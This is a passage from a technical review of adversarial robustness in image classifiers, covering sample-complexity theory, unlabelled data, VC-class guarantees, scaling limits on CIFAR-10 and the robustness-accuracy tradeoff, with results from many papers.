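They also trained networks on class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and for each subset and test budget they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough for accuracy to level off, and standard accuracy did so well before robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the training set almost perfectly even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test set. These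 experiments agree with the theory, but because they cover only a few networks trained with PGD, while the lower bound covers every algorithm, they can't separate a limit set by the data from the inefficiency of 2018 training methods.

### The extra samples need no labels

In the Gaussian problem, one labelled sample gives a classifier that labels new inputs almost perfectly. A learner can use it to label further inputs, then average those inputs as if the predicted labels were real. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that one labelled sample plus on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones gives a robust error of at most 1%. This is the same number of samples, up to a constant factor, as when all of them are labelled.

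Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result that starts from a much worse classifier, with a standard error of up to one third. The final average is a multiple of θ plus noise that fades as inputs are added. Each wrong label shrinks the multiple without changing its direction, and only the direction matters for classification. Irrelevant inputs do more harm. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class, the learner needs about twice as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them did, and so about four times as many inputs in total.

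Both groups tested this on photographs by hiding labels they had. Carmon and colleagues trained on SVHN's core set of 73,000 labelled images and got 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. They then added 531,000 images without their labels, using a method they call robust self-training, and robust accuracy rose to 86.0%. With the true labels, it reached 86.4%. Standard accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% without the extra labels and to 97.5% with them.

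Uesato and colleagues started with far fewer labels. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, 4,000 labelled images gave 32.5% robust accuracy, adding 32,000 unlabelled images gave 54.1%, and labelling those as well gave 55.5%. On SVHN at a budget of 0.01, starting with 1,000 labels, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. In both cases, adding the images without labels gave more than nine-tenths of the improvement from adding them with labels. The unlabelled images came from the same datasets as the labelled ones, with their labels hidden, which is close to the best case for this approach.

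### Guarantees for every distribution

Learning theorists also look for guarantees that hold for any data distribution. They measure a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to this dimension, and picking the member with the fewest training errors is enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that picking a member can fail for robust learning, even with a VC dimension of 1 and unlimited data. At the core of their construction, each classifier has its own weak points within the perturbation budget of some inputs, so a member that is robust on the training inputs may be fragile on all the others. But no two members share a weak point, so a majority vote of three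 is right everywhere. A learner that outputs such a vote is called "improper" because the vote is not a member of the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro also proved that improper learners succeed for every class of finite VC dimension, though their bound on the number of examples was sometimes exponential in that dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced the bound to one proportional to the VC dimension when some member of the class is perfectly robust. The method takes a vote among classifiers trained robustly on random resamples of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, then matched the requirement of ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, even when no member is perfectly robust.

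So in the worst case over distributions, robustness requires no extra data. This is compatible with the Gaussian result because that distribution is much easier than the worst case. Linear classifiers on 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, and some distributions require on the order of that many examples with or without an adversary, whereas the Gaussian problem requires only one for standard learning and on the order of √d for robust learning. The new guarantees also apply to votes among robustly trained classifiers, whose number may be exponential in the VC dimension, while practitioners usually train one network.

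### When robustness takes exponentially more data

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether the gap could be wider than √d. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) showed that it can be, with a theorem they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learner always reaches 100% standard accuracy on these problems, but every learner has less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the family.

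In each problem, the first d − 1 features are independent coin flips, +1 or −1, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to each combination of them. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ:

$$x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad y=\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad x_d=\delta y$$

The family contains one problem for every possible rule. A classifier that uses the sign of the last feature is always right on unmodified inputs, but an adversary can set that feature to zero with a change of size δ. If φ is known, a classifier can ignore the last feature, round the others to +1 or −1 and apply the rule. This classifier is perfectly robust to any perturbation smaller than 1.

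φ is hard to learn. With n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the construction uses d = 23 features, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. The training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Since φ can be any rule, the labels of the seen combinations carry no information about the labels of the unseen ones, so the learner has to guess those. Its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. Each extra feature doubles the number of examples needed.

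This is compatible with the VC guarantees, because a class containing every possible φ has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. It also relies on rules deliberately chosen to have no structure. An image classifier, by contrast, has a basis for generalising, because similar photographs usually have the same label.

Prach and Lampert also proved that a number of examples exponential in the input dimension d is always enough. If each input coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ, then inputs from different classes are at least 2δ apart. The input space can be covered by ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of width δ. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, on average at least 99% of new inputs share a box with a training example. After a perturbation of up to δ/2, such an input is still closer to that example than to any example from another class, so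 a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly.

This turns the classifier from Yang and colleagues' existence proof into one that a learner could build, but the theorem requires roughly 10^3,700 images for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count allows, and Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28 from the distances between CIFAR-10 images. Even so, they calculate that a useful nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10^31 images. Any practical method therefore has to generalise better than one that stores neighbours.

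To test how much data matters for real networks, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 while holding total computation constant. They used networks whose output can't change by more than their input does, which makes robustness easy to certify, and considered perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 followed different parts of the same S-shaped curve, in which accuracy stays near chance when data are scarce and levels off again near the top. Extra computation on a fixed training set helped much less than extra data. Adding up to a million generated images continued to improve accuracy, but the gains were smaller when the network stayed the same size.

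They then checked whether CIFAR-10 resembles their construction. They split the images into 3,072 directions (principal components), ordered by how much the images vary along each, and trained an ordinary network and a robust one on selected directions.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
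| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The weak directions correspond to the tiny last feature in the construction. They account for 2% of the variance, and an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone, while the robust network does no better than chance. They are a concrete example of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues define very generally. But the 512 strongest directions alone give 91% standard accuracy and almost the same robust accuracy as the full images. CIFAR-10 is therefore a much milder case than the construction, where a learner needs exponentially many examples to learn anything from the strong features.

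### How far more data could go on CIFAR-10

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much robustness more data and larger networks would buy. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and varied the quality of the images as well. For images of a given quality, they fitted the test loss with

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

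where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better synthetic images lowered E and made additional images more useful. With good images, the most efficient plan was to increase N and D at about the same rate. Training on this plan produced the model that still leads RobustBench.

The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. By the paper's own formula for compute, the largest runs behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the prediction extrapolates to four billion times as much compute. It also assumes the architectures and training methods of 2024. A better method could change both the rate of improvement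 and the estimated ceiling.

The human study mentioned earlier gives some independent support for a ceiling below 100%. Its three raters labelled the attacked images about 25 points less accurately than the unmodified originals. Assuming people would correctly label every attacked image the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Of the 727 images judged invalid, 39% were deceptive, meaning the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. Most of the others showed no clear object.

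The close match may be partly a coincidence, since the attacks targeted the model rather than people. Invalid images do not explain the model's shortfall, because excluding them raises both its robust accuracy (from 73.71% to 79.49%) and the human estimate (from 90.46% to 96.46%), which leaves the gap at about 17 points.

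## The view that limited data and training methods cause the loss

A shortage of examples may also be why adversarial training makes a network worse on unmodified images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, set out the puzzle with two CIFAR-10 networks:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |
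| Robust accuracy, training images | not reported | 100% |
| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Much as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained network fits its training images even under attack, and its extra errors occur only on new images. Adversarial training also seems to add only correct examples, provided the perturbations are consistent, meaning that they don't change the correct label. A perturbed image of a horse is then still correctly labelled "horse", and more correct examples should help.

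### A staircase and a straight line

The 2019 paper describes a problem in which the best predictor is robust, yet adversarial training still lowers accuracy. Most inputs are whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), but a small share lie less than half a unit to one side of a whole number. The correct output is the nearest whole number, plus some noise. Apart from the noise, the graph of the output is a staircase, so these small shifts in the input don't change it. The learner fits a smooth curve with a penalty on bending. This training problem is convex, so the learner always finds the best curve, and failed optimisation can't explain the result.

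Most of the data fall on the first five steps. Ordinary training fits them with a straight line, which is also correct at whole numbers missing from the training set and slightly wrong only at the rare shifted inputs. Adversarial training forces the curve to be flat around every training point and to climb in between, and this more complex curve extrapolates badly to steps without training data. As a result, adversarial training has a higher standard error than ordinary training with 40 samples. Its error is lower with 25,000 samples, because they cover every step and it also gets the shifted inputs right.

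If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust function is a flat line, and adversarial training helps by averaging out noise. The harm it does in the staircase example therefore depends on there being a simple, non-robust predictor that is almost as accurate as the complicated robust one.

### How correct examples can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, worked out the mechanism for linear regression without noise. The correct output is the weighted sum θ*·x. The learner has fewer examples than features, so many predictors fit the data exactly, and it picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters). Large networks also usually fit their training data exactly, and the training procedure determines which of the many possible fits they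 reach. Standard error here means the average squared error on unmodified inputs.

Suppose θ* = (1, 0, θ₃) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Its output determines θ₃ but not the other two parameters, so the smallest predictor that fits is (0, 0, θ₃), which is wrong by 1 in the first parameter. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, the standard error is the sum of the squared parameter errors, each multiplied by the variance of its feature. If the first two features have variances of 1 and 10, the standard error is 1.

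Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, which is 1. The first two parameters must then add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 for each. The standard error becomes

$$1\times0.5^2+10\times0.5^2=2.75 .$$

The estimate has moved closer to θ* in ordinary distance, from 1 to about 0.71. But half of the weight is now on the second feature, which should have none, and that feature varies so much that the mistake causes large prediction errors.

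Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper gives the general rule. With Σ for the matrix of input variances and covariances, the standard error falls by

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

when the learner adds the extra data. Here v is the part of θ* that the extra data newly pin down, and w is the part that remains unknown. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the error rises by 1.75.

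Extra data cannot raise the standard error if any one of three conditions holds. The first is that all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so the norm the learner minimises matches the one that determines its error. With both variances equal to 1, the extra example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. The second is that the training and extra inputs together span the whole space, which leaves nothing unknown. The third is that the only extra input lies along one of the principal directions of the data. For instance, the input (1, 0, 0) would have brought the error to zero.

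The harm comes from limited data combined with a training method that tends to produce the wrong kind of simple solution. The harm disappears with enough varied examples. The theorem covers only linear regression, and nobody has an equally exact description of the solutions that training tends to produce in deep networks.

### Robust self-training

The same analysis suggests a remedy, which is to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinary model on typical inputs. Robust self-training (RST), which Carmon and colleagues had used to raise robust accuracy, does this in three steps:

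1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with a loss that covers the unmodified inputs as well as their worst perturbations.

For noiseless linear regression with consistent perturbations and unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that RST never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. In the theorem, RST selects from the predictors that fit the labelled data and give the same output under every allowed perturbation, choosing the one whose predictions on unmodified inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The true predictor θ* belongs to this set, and moving from the ordinary model to the nearest point of such a set can't increase the distance to any member of the set. Because distance is measured by differences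 in predictions, the standard error can't rise.

The earlier example shows the size of the effect. Let θ₃ = 1 and let the adversary add or subtract (1, 1, −1), which leaves the correct output of every input unchanged and turns the training input (0, 0, 1) into (1, 1, 0). If the inputs are normally distributed, the errors are:

| Method | Estimate of θ* | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
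| Ordinary training | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | about 3.6 |
| Training on perturbed examples too | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Training on the perturbed examples lowers the robust error but raises the standard error, which is the usual tradeoff. RST lowers both, because the unlabelled inputs show that errors in the second parameter add substantially to prediction error.

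The 2020 paper also tested RST on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images from a web collection:

| Method | Extra images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| RST with adversarial training | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
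| RST with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points, and RST recovered 4.5 of them. But the ordinary network also improved when trained with the same extra images, and its standard accuracy was then 4.6 points higher than RST's. The reported robust accuracies are probably too high because they were measured with a 20-step gradient attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

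The loss also depends on the kind of perturbation. When the adversary could rotate and shift the images instead of changing pixel values, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. RST raised it further, to 95.8%.

### Does the loss grow or shrink with more data?

If finite data cause the loss, it should shrink as the training set grows. But in earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added data. They took this as support for a conflict between accuracy and robustness that more data can't remove.

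In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on between 1,250 and all 50,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, and found that the loss in standard accuracy shrank as the training set grew. They expected it to vanish with enough data. They attributed the drop on MNIST to poor optimisation, because with a different random initialisation adversarial training converged faster and standard accuracy didn't fall. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, most of the MNIST drop was also avoidable. At a budget of 0.3, adversarial training lowered their network's standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%, but training on half ordinary and half attacked images gave 99.17%, with almost the same robust accuracy (89.51% instead of 89.92%).

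On CIFAR-10, the two observations may describe different parts of one curve, since the 2019 paper also notes that with about 100 images the robust network can be slightly better. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, derived such a curve for two Gaussian classes. Each weight must lie between −W and W, and the learner maximises the average of the classifier's output times the label. Ordinary training sets each weight to W or −W, matching the sign of the feature's sample mean (the average of feature times label). Robust training does the same if the sample mean is larger than ε in absolute value, and sets the weight to zero if it is smaller.

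Take one feature with a true mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and W = 1. The ordinary model's average score on unmodified inputs then exceeds the robust model's by these amounts:

| Training examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at ε = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gap at ε = 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

At the smaller budget, the gap grows and then closes, because the sample mean settles near 1 as the sample grows and both models use the feature. At the larger budget, the robust model becomes more likely to give the feature zero weight. Chen and colleagues proved both patterns, but their gaps are twice as large because their formula gives a weight of −W in cases where zero has a lower robust loss.

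*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) describes three regimes for a robust model's loss on unmodified inputs. With a weak adversary, more data always reduce the loss. With a strong adversary, whose budget is at least as large as the class mean, more data eventually increase it. For budgets slightly below the class mean, the paper reports that the loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. This middle regime appears to come from the same mistake. If the learner uses a weight of zero where it should, the loss falls steadily at every budget below the class mean.

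The results for the other two regimes hold, and they correspond to the two sides of the dispute. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues objected that a strong adversary changes the correct answer, so only the weak regime describes imperceptible perturbations. This is an assumption about photographs that Min and colleagues can't test with their simulations.

Later results have also not confirmed that the loss vanishes. CIFAR-10 models trained to be robust at 8/255 are still less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinarily trained models, although the best come much closer than the 2019 network did. This is true even with hundreds of millions of synthetic training images, though these are not equivalent to new photographs.

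Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* that, with few examples, adversarial training can raise the robust error when attacks aim directly at the informative part of the input. Suppose the first of 1,000 features is +6 or −6 according to the label, the rest are noise, and the adversary can move the first feature by 4.5. A classifier that uses only this feature is perfectly robust. But adversarial training on 50 examples amounts to ordinary training on data whose first feature is +1.5 or −1.5, so the learner relies more on noise that happens to separate the 50 examples. By the paper's formula, the robust error is about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training. Clarysse and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised the robust error on small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attack that covers a 2 × 2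 patch of the image, but helped when there was enough data.

### Are the classifiers too simple?

More data won't help if the learner considers only classifiers that can't be both accurate and robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proposed this as an alternative to explaining the tradeoff by a conflict in the data. As in Schmidt and colleagues' binary model, every feature in the paper's main example is +1 or −1, and rounding undoes the attack. Here each feature matches the label 51% of the time, and the adversary can change it by 0.5. A linear classifier can't round, so one that adds up many features is almost always right without an attack but almost always wrong under one, however much data it is trained on.

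The linear classifiers face a steep tradeoff. One that uses a single feature has 51% standard and 51% robust accuracy. One that adds up three features has 51.5% standard accuracy, but it survives an attack only if all three are right, which happens 13% of the time. For classifiers that add up any chosen set of features, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ \ge\ 1$$

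for some positive constant γ that depends on the budget. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error approaches 100%.

Rounding is a small addition to a classifier, but a second example requires far more. It combines a fragile feature that reveals the label with a function that takes exponential time to compute. Prach and Lampert's later construction is similar, but the obstacle there is the amount of training data, whereas in this example it is the complexity of the classifier, which remains even for someone who knows the distribution.

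Raghunathan and colleagues replied that networks which fit their training images perfectly under attack are evidently expressive enough. However, Li and colleagues proved that being robust on new inputs can take far more parameters than fitting the training points robustly, so a network that fits its training images under attack may still be too small to be robust on new ones.

Morris and colleagues bound how far robustness shifts the decision boundary, to order √ε or ε, when the learner can choose a classifier of any shape. They contrast this bound with tradeoffs between robustness and accuracy among simple classifiers. The contrast applies to Nakkiran's theorem but not to that of Tsipras and colleagues, where the tradeoff remains even with a richer model.

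The bound limits distance rather than error, and for images it may be too loose to be useful even for distance. The constant in the order-ε version typically grows in proportion to the number of features, d. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, d times ε is about 96, but no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the bound rules nothing out unless the remaining constant is very small.

Their theorem for finite training sets requires between about 1/ε^(1.5d) and 1/ε^(3d) examples. Ignoring constants, even the lower figure is about 10^6,900 images for CIFAR-10. The result makes it plausible that a flexible classifier loses little accuracy at small budgets, but it gives no reason to expect a network trained on 50,000 images to find such a classifier.

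### Gains from recent training methods

If current methods cause part of the loss, better ones should recover it without extra data. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) found that when an attack fools an adversarially trained network, the network's outputs typically change less than when the attack fails. Wang and Liu concluded that training pushes too hard for constant outputs. Their method, RPAT, adds a term that makes the outputs change evenly along the path from an image to its attacked version. RAAT, the method in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), instead uses weaker perturbations for training images near the decision boundary. It also trains the network to give consistent predictions on blends of two altered versions of an image.

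All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. ResNet-18 is a small network, and ReBAT is a 2023 method that Wang and Liu extended.

| Network | Baseline | Standard / robust | New method | Standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | RPAT | 83.20% / 48.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% |
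| WideResNet-34-10 | ReBAT | 85.25% / 54.78% | ReBAT with RPAT | 86.76% / 54.97% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial training | 87.49% / 50.96% | RAAT | 87.54% / 51.76% |

Both measures improve in every row, so the baselines could have done better with the same data. But standard accuracy rises by 0.05 to 1.5 points, and the smallest gain is well within the variation between training runs. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with RAAT is still more than seven points less accurate on unmodified images than RobustBench's ordinary network of the same design.
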